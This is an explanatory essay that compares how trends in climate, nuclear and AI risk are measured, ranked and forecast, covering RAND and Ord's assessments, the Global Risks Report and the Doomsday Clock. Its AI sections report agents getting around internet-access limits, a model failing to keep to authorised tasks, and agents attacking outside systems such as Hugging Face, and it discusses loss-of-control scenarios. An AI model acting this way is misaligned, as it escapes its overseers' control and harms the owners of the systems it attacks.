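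A better argument for keeping RCP 8.5 is that it helps researchers study extreme warming. Thawing permafrost and weaker absorption by land and oceans could raise carbon dioxide concentrations above what human emissions alone would produce. Hausfather and Peters accept that such feedbacks are uncertain. These feedbacks are a reason to study high concentrations, but they don't justify forecasting a fivefold increase in coal use.

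Expectations fell for at least three reasons, and only some of them reflect a real change in the danger:

- The scenario overestimated coal from the start, so part of the fall is evidential.
- Clean energy became much cheaper. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010.
- Governments passed climate policies. The IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated that these were already preventing emissions of several billion tonnes a year, compared with total emissions of 59 billion tonnes in 2019.

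Nobody can divide the credit exactly, partly because policy also made clean energy cheaper. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to private research, larger factories and manufacturing experience, which governments had encouraged by creating demand for solar power.

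Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the next set of standard scenarios, now consider emissions as high as RCP 8.5 implausible. They cite climate policy, recent emissions and the cost of renewable energy.

### Reversals since 2025

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had previously left in November 2020 and rejoined the following February. In July 2025 Congress ended many tax credits for wind and solar power early. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on car emissions.

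UNEP estimates that US policy changes could add 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming, so a reversal can matter. But the extra emissions it projects for 2035 are less than 3% of the current global total. Returning to RCP 8.5 would require countries to build an enormous number of coal plants, often where solar power is now cheaper. Even if a government repealed its subsidies within a year, manufacturers would still know how to make cheap solar panels.

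The withdrawal could have a larger indirect effect if other countries weakened their own pledges in response. But countries that depend on imported fuel might keep their pledges because clean energy saves them money.

### The response to AI in 2026

In 2026, AI companies responded to some dangers within weeks. OpenAI announced in August that, for two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

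The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with software tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

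In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Even so, Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

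The pauses show that these companies can stop quickly, even at some commercial cost. But OpenAI's largest pauses came after its agents had already attacked or probed outside systems, and each company decided for itself when to resume. There is little evidence yet that a company would stay paused for a year while its rivals carried on.

A short pause delays growth in AI capability but doesn't cap it. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause makes every later level arrive about two weeks late and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The delay may still be useful if researchers fix a serious problem during it. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more AI in October than in September, so the company's September pause had either ended by then or left much of its work unaffected.

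Governments have added some outside pressure. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that such access can reveal a lot, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication.

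The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies that make the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, and its rules for AI in certain regulated products until August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced models takes effect on 1 January 2027.

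The EU's fines could restrain AI developers for longer than a voluntary pause would, but their effect will depend on whether the European Commission imposes them and can detect a problem before a model causes harm.

### Speed, reversibility and enforcement

| | How fast people can respond | How easily they can reverse it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Days for an order to withdraw weapons, usually years for a treaty | Weeks to reload bombers, years to replace dismantled warheads | Only the states themselves |
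| Climate change | Years to pass laws, decades to replace power plants and vehicles | A year to leave the Paris Agreement, much longer to undo cheap clean energy | National courts and regulators, but nobody can enforce Paris targets |
| AI | Days for a company to pause, years for a law | Almost immediately for a pause | The company itself, or the EU under its AI law |

A policy response has to be fast compared with the growth of the driver. If a driver doubles every T years and people take D years to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before they do. Over a two-year delay, the excess carbon dioxide in the air would grow by about 4% at its average rate since 1959, the US nuclear stockpile would more than double at its 1950s rate, and an AI time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold. The danger from AI need not grow as fast as the time horizon, but lawmakers could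 easily end up regulating systems quite different from the ones they debated. The EU first proposed its AI law in April 2021, more than five years before the European Commission could fine the makers of general-purpose models.

Slow policy responses can last longer than fast ones because people build them into equipment and institutions. Warheads stay dismantled and solar plants stay in place after the government that paid for the work leaves office. The climate response is therefore slow but hard to undo completely. The fastest responses to AI risk are the easiest to reverse, since a company can end a pause in development with one decision.

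### Putting policy into a forecast

A forecaster who claims that a risk is growing should state what policies they are assuming. Someone who forecasts that "AI risk will double every year", without adding "if safeguards stay as they are", is also predicting how companies and governments will behave.

Forecasters can estimate the risk under each plausible policy and then weight the estimates by how likely each policy is, as with the slow and rapid scenarios for AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war over ten years at 2% if the three largest nuclear powers agree on limits and 3% if they don't. If a deal has a 30% chance, the overall forecast is 2.7%, and it should rise to 3% if talks collapse. Publishing all these figures lets readers see whether a later change in the forecast comes from the chance of a deal or from the risk of war with or without one.

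A forecast of the risk if a policy is adopted does not necessarily show what the policy would achieve. For example, governments might halt AI training only after a terrible accident, so a forecaster could rate catastrophe as more likely in a world with a halt than in one without, even while believing that the halt would reduce the danger. To avoid this confusion, forecasters should compare outcomes with and without the policy in otherwise similar circumstances.

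These forecasts are also hard to check because only one of the policies will happen. If governments agree on limits, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Forecasters can still be tested on their predictions of whether the policy would happen and of near-term results, such as the number of deployed warheads.

Comparisons between risks should use the same assumption about policy. People often project AI capability as if nobody will respond, but use climate projections that include every policy already in place. This makes AI risk seem to grow faster, and climate risk seem more contained, than a consistent comparison would. Assuming that current policies will continue isn't neutral either, since governments can strengthen them or repeal them, as the United States has done. A fair comparison would give at least two forecasts for each risk, one with today's safeguards unchanged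 and one with the responses the forecaster expects.

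## Official assessments, risk rankings and the Doomsday Clock

Several organisations and researchers try to sum up all the evidence about a risk in one verdict, rank or symbol. They mostly draw on the same measurements, models and forecasts, so when they disagree, they may be answering different questions.

### Two verdicts from 2024

In February 2024 Ord reviewed how existential risk had changed in the roughly five years since he finished his book *The Precipice*. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI he saw many changes but no clear direction.

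In the book, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. He gave no new figures in 2024 because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. He therefore still considered AI roughly a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, although nuclear war was the risk he thought had clearly grown.

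Ord saw both good and bad news in AI. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to defeat an opponent and had no information about human values. Language models are not inherently agents, and they have been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord also thought their abilities might plateau near the human level, because they learn from human text. But he worried that a race between the world's largest companies would lead to riskier releases. He welcomed governments' responses, including a US executive order on AI safety and a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union.

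In an assessment for the US government published in October 2024, Willis and colleagues expected the risks from climate change and nuclear war to rise over the next decade. Their table of trends also lists the risk from AI as increasing, but they explain in the text that the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence.

The two assessments disagree only about climate change, where they are based on different comparisons. Ord compared two estimates, made about five years apart, of the danger over roughly the same century. Willis and colleagues compared the present with the coming decade. The outlook for the century can improve between two estimates even if the risk is still expected to rise over the next ten years.

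They also used different thresholds for harm. Ord counted only permanent losses of humanity's prospects, so the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity reassured him because it made extreme warming look less likely. Willis and colleagues also counted lesser harms, which look more likely under the new range.

The choice of period also matters. Past emissions will cause more warming in the next decade whatever governments do, but the most extreme outcomes would come much later. Willis and colleagues judged climate risk to be rising but low. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1% and thought a global climate catastrophe unlikely by 2050.

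### How RAND reached its verdict

Willis and colleagues estimated likelihoods and consequences only where they thought it feasible. They searched databases of published, unclassified research and asked the same questions about each of six risks: what could cause a catastrophe, what harm it would do, how the risk might change in the next decade, and what people could do about it. For each risk, they described pathways from cause to harm, an approach sometimes called a storyline. It shows which steps researchers understand and where someone could intervene.

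Willis and colleagues graded the evidence in words and on a chart, where they plotted its quality against the geographic extent of the harm. They found the least evidence for AI. They had medium confidence in what researchers know about recovery from a catastrophe, because there are some historical examples, but low confidence about how a catastrophe might lead to a collapse of civilisation or to extinction.

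They gave two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. The first was a lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They argued that asking experts for numbers would not solve this, because the experts lack the same evidence. The second reason was that the six risks arise from very different processes, so comparing their probabilities would hide more than it revealed. An asteroid's orbit follows known physical laws, while the chance of nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made.

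The drawback of this method is that a risk that grows by 5% in a decade gets the same "increasing" label as one that grows tenfold. Even without numbers, the label also implies a judgement that the risk's probability or harm will be higher.

### The two verdicts after 2025 and 2026

Ord's view of extreme warming has held up fairly well. Despite the reversals of US policy, UNEP's latest projection of 2.8°C under current policies is still far below the warming expected under the highest emissions pathway. The continued warming also fits RAND's verdict. Willis and colleagues had already cited studies suggesting that warming was accelerating, so later evidence of acceleration mostly confirms what they expected.

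Both assessments predicted that nuclear dangers would increase, and the main drivers have since worsened. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and SIPRI's estimate of usable warheads rose, though only slightly and partly because of a reassessment of Russia's forces. No country has yet built the much larger arsenals that Ord feared might create a path to extinction.

The evidence on AI has changed most. Companies have turned language models into agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI in January 2025, although the European Union has since gained the power to fine AI developers. By Ord's own criteria, these changes have on balance increased the danger.

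Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within thirty years. They described scenarios of catastrophe after a loss of control as thought exercises rather than evidence-based concerns. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of a takeover, so they don't refute the thirty-year judgement. But there is now direct evidence of AI agents attacking outside systems without permission, which makes it harder to defend the claim that concerns about loss of control aren't based on evidence.

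### Putting sudden and slow deaths on one scale

The simplest way to compare a sudden risk with a slow one is to average the harm over time, as insurers do with fires and floods. For example, a 0.2% chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people averages out to 200,000 deaths a year.

In 2014 the World Health Organization projected that climate change would cause 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, a slow toll of about the same size. The projection covered a few causes, mainly childhood undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat, and left out others, such as war and the effects of economic damage.

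The two risks have similar average death tolls, but the timing of the deaths is very different. In any ten years, the slow risk kills about 2.5 million people, while there is a 98% chance that the war does not happen.

To see how the order can change, suppose the slow risk causes no deaths this year, but the number of deaths then rises by 10,000 each year, reaching 250,000 a year after 25 years. The yearly chance of war stays at 0.2%, and a war could happen more than once.

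| Comparison | Sudden risk | Slow risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over 10 years | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Expected deaths over 80 years | 16 million | 32 million |
| Over 80 years, with later deaths discounted by 3% a year | 6.2 million | 7.8 million |
| Over 80 years, with later deaths discounted by 5% a year | 4.1 million | 3.8 million |
| Chance of 10 million deaths in a single year, within 80 years | 15% | 0% |
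| Chance that total deaths pass 10 million within 80 years | 15% | 100% |

The sudden risk ranks higher in three of the six rows, even though only the slow risk is growing. Extending the time horizon from ten years to eighty reverses the order, because the slow risk's toll has time to build up. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% reverses it again. Economists discount future money partly because people can invest it in the meantime, but many philosophers reject the idea that a death counts for less simply because it happens later.

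The last two rows use the same number of deaths and differ only in whether they must all occur in one year. With a threshold of a tenth of humanity, neither risk would count, because a single war in this example kills 100 million people and the slow risk kills 32 million over 80 years.

Thresholds can also exclude harm that people have grown used to. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and heart and circulatory disease more than 20 million. Both would pass the lower threshold every year, but hardly anyone calls them global catastrophes, which suggests that people use the term for something new and sudden. The RAND scale also emphasizes sudden deaths, since it grades mortality by deaths "within a few years" but damage to ecosystems over periods of up to centuries.

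AI could belong on either side of this comparison. According to a RAND newsletter, Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND authors, is more concerned about small harms that add up than about a sudden event. "Like climate change, AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe," he said. Such a catastrophe might take away people's control over their lives without killing anyone, so a scale based on deaths would not measure it.

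### Britain's separate lists

The UK Government avoids putting acute and chronic risks on a common scale by covering them in separate documents. It places the acute risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, but does not score the 26 chronic ones.

The register's grid has broad bands. In the 2023 edition, one likelihood band ran from 1% to 5% and the next from 5% to 25%, so a risk could grow almost fivefold without changing grade, while a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% would move it up one. The top impact grade began at just over 1,000 deaths, whereas the lower threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million. The register also grades risks by their harm to the United Kingdom, so a nuclear exchange abroad could receive a lower grade than its worldwide death toll would suggest.

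Keeping the lists separate lets officials plan an emergency response for sudden risks and decades of investment for chronic ones. But ministers still have to divide money between the two, and they can't work out from either list how much prevention of sudden disasters is worth giving up to slow chronic ones.

### The Global Risks Report

The World Academy of Art and Science compared risk reports going back to 1979 and found that their emphasis depends on the role of the organisation that writes them. Insurers look for new liabilities, intelligence agencies stress security, and development organisations stress human welfare.

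The best-known ranking is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which the organisers of the annual Davos meeting published in January. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people about 33 risks. It asked them to estimate the likely impact, or severity, of each risk over two years and over ten. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
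|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade restrictions | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Armed conflict involving states | 5 | Outside the top ten |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | Outside the top ten | 3 |

The World Economic Forum found that AI rises further than any other risk between its shorter-term and longer-term lists, so respondents expect AI to matter more relative to other risks in the longer term. The ranks don't show how much more dangerous they expect AI to become. Because both ranks come from the same survey, they also don't show whether respondents grew more worried over the past year.

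A rank can also change when the risk hasn't. If respondents score climate change at 5 out of 7 in two successive years, while three other risks rise from 4.9 to 5.1, climate change falls three places. Most environmental risks did fall in the 2026 two-year ranking, but the World Economic Forum also reported lower severity scores for most of them. The lower scores are better evidence than the ranks that concern has declined, but they measure opinion, and the planet continued to warm while they fell.

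Rank and risk also differ for war. Armed conflict ranked second among immediate risks for 2026, chosen by 14% of respondents, MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* reported. It had ranked first the year before, according to the World Economic Forum. Yet Rustad counted more conflicts involving states in 2025 than in any other year since 1946. Conflict probably lost first place because respondents had become even more worried about economic confrontation.

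The survey question is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely but would be terrible could reasonably call its "likely impact" either high or low. Nuclear war has no rank of its own, because the survey groups nuclear weapons with biological and chemical ones and includes conventional wars under armed conflict.

Other organisations publish essays instead of a ranking. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026), for example, includes a contribution on the stability of the Earth system by Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, co-chairs of the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists. The foundation doesn't necessarily endorse its authors' views. Essays can be better than rankings at explaining how a risk works, but a change in tone between editions may only reflect a change of author.

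### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein and scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons in the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. In 1947 the Bulletin put the Doomsday Clock on the cover of its magazine, with midnight standing for catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board now sets the clock every year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

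Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the Bulletin's cover, first set the Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. The Bulletin moved the clock to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear devices, and back to twelve in 1963, after they agreed to ban most nuclear tests. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes. In recent years the Bulletin has switched from minutes to seconds, which allows smaller changes.

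On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its reasons included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). On nuclear risk, the Bulletin pointed to military operations in three regions during 2025 that could have escalated. On AI, it described rapidly growing investment and use alongside doubts about accuracy.

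Critics object that the clock has no fixed scale. Nobody has defined what a second stands for, so the move from 89 to 85 seconds does not correspond to any particular increase in danger. In 1991 the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times as far away as 85 seconds, but the Bulletin does not claim that the world is now twelve times as dangerous. The clock's subject has also broadened from nuclear danger to include climate change, which the Bulletin added in 2007. If nuclear risk fell while AI risk rose, the hands might not move.

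The Cuban missile crisis shows a limit of the Doomsday Clock as a measure of risk. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before the crisis, did not move during it, and went back to twelve the following year. The Bulletin explains that the crisis lasted only a few weeks and that the two governments soon learned from it, for example by setting up the hotline. This means the clock is meant to follow longer-term conditions and can miss a brief rise in the hazard rate, even when that rise accounts for much of a decade's danger.

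The Bulletin replies more broadly that the clock is not a forecast. It compares its work to a doctor's diagnosis, which combines test results with factors that are harder to measure and warns what could happen without treatment. This is a fair defence of the clock as a warning. But the Bulletin has only one world to assess, so it cannot check its judgments against thousands of cases as doctors can.

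A change in the Doomsday Clock is weak evidence of the size of a trend, but it can be evidence of its direction because the board publishes its reasons. Readers can check those reasons, such as whether a treaty expired or emissions rose, and ignore the number of seconds. The reasons also show which risks the board thought had changed.

### Counting the same danger twice

Separate assessments of AI, climate change and nuclear weapons can count the same danger more than once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) covers the overlap between AI and global security, and Willis and colleagues describe several ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. A faulty system connected to nuclear command could launch a weapon unintentionally, though they consider this the least likely route. An AI system that advises leaders could report an attack that isn't happening. Or a government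 could strike first because it trusts AI to find all of its enemy's missiles.

Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.5%, including a 0.1% chance of a nuclear war in which AI plays a decisive part. A separate estimate puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3%, including the same 0.1%. Adding the two figures gives 0.8%, but that counts the 0.1% twice, so the chance of a catastrophe of either kind is 0.7%.

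Double counting can also exaggerate a trend. If the chance of a war caused by AI doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the nuclear figure rises to 0.6% and the AI figure to 0.4%. Their sum rises by a quarter, from 0.8% to 1%, while the true total rises by only a seventh, from 0.7% to 0.8%.

One way to avoid counting a catastrophe twice is to assign it to a single category, based for example on the weapon that kills people. A nuclear war caused by AI then counts only as a nuclear risk, and AI looks safer than it is. Some respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey may have done something similar. The Forum suggested that AI ranked low over two years because respondents saw it as distant or as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

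Another solution is to ask how much the total risk would fall without each cause. This question is more useful for policy, but the answers may not add up to the total risk. For example, a drought made worse by climate change could cause a crisis between India and Pakistan, and an AI system could then raise a false alarm. If the resulting war would not have happened without both, removing either one would have prevented it, so this method attributes the whole war to each.

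Willis and colleagues partly avoid the problem by plotting AI twice on their chart, once for its effects on existing risks and once for artificial general intelligence with goals that don't match ours. They also note that AI could reduce other risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. An assessment that counts only AI's harmful effects on other risks would overstate the total risk.

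### Should anyone compare experts' probabilities?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise ranking existential risks by the probabilities experts assign them. They argue that the researchers who study these risks are a small and unrepresentative group whose values affect what they count as a catastrophe. Experts also have no record of past extinctions to test their estimates against. Estimating each hazard separately can distract from how disasters combine and from the weaknesses in society that make them worse. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people and methods in the field, and more democratic decisions about which risks to accept.

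Defenders of probabilities reply that people who refuse to give numbers still compare risks. A government that spends ten times as much on one risk as on another has already compared them, perhaps without noticing. Words are also easy to misunderstand, since one person may use "unlikely" for 20% and another for 1%. With numbers, people can see that they disagree and ask each other for reasons.

The criticism is strongest when different experts estimate different risks. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists rated AI as more dangerous than nuclear specialists rated nuclear weapons, but superforecasters, who judged both, rated AI as less dangerous. The difference between the specialists' figures might reflect who chooses each career as much as how dangerous each technology is. Asking the same people about every risk removes this problem, but it doesn't make them representative or supply the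 missing evidence.

Experts have no special authority over many of the choices that reversed the order in the worked example. Nuclear specialists know more than most people about how a war might start, but not about whether a death in fifty years should count for less than a death today. Governments could ask experts for the probabilities, with ranges and reasons, and let the public decide the threshold, the period and the value of later lives.
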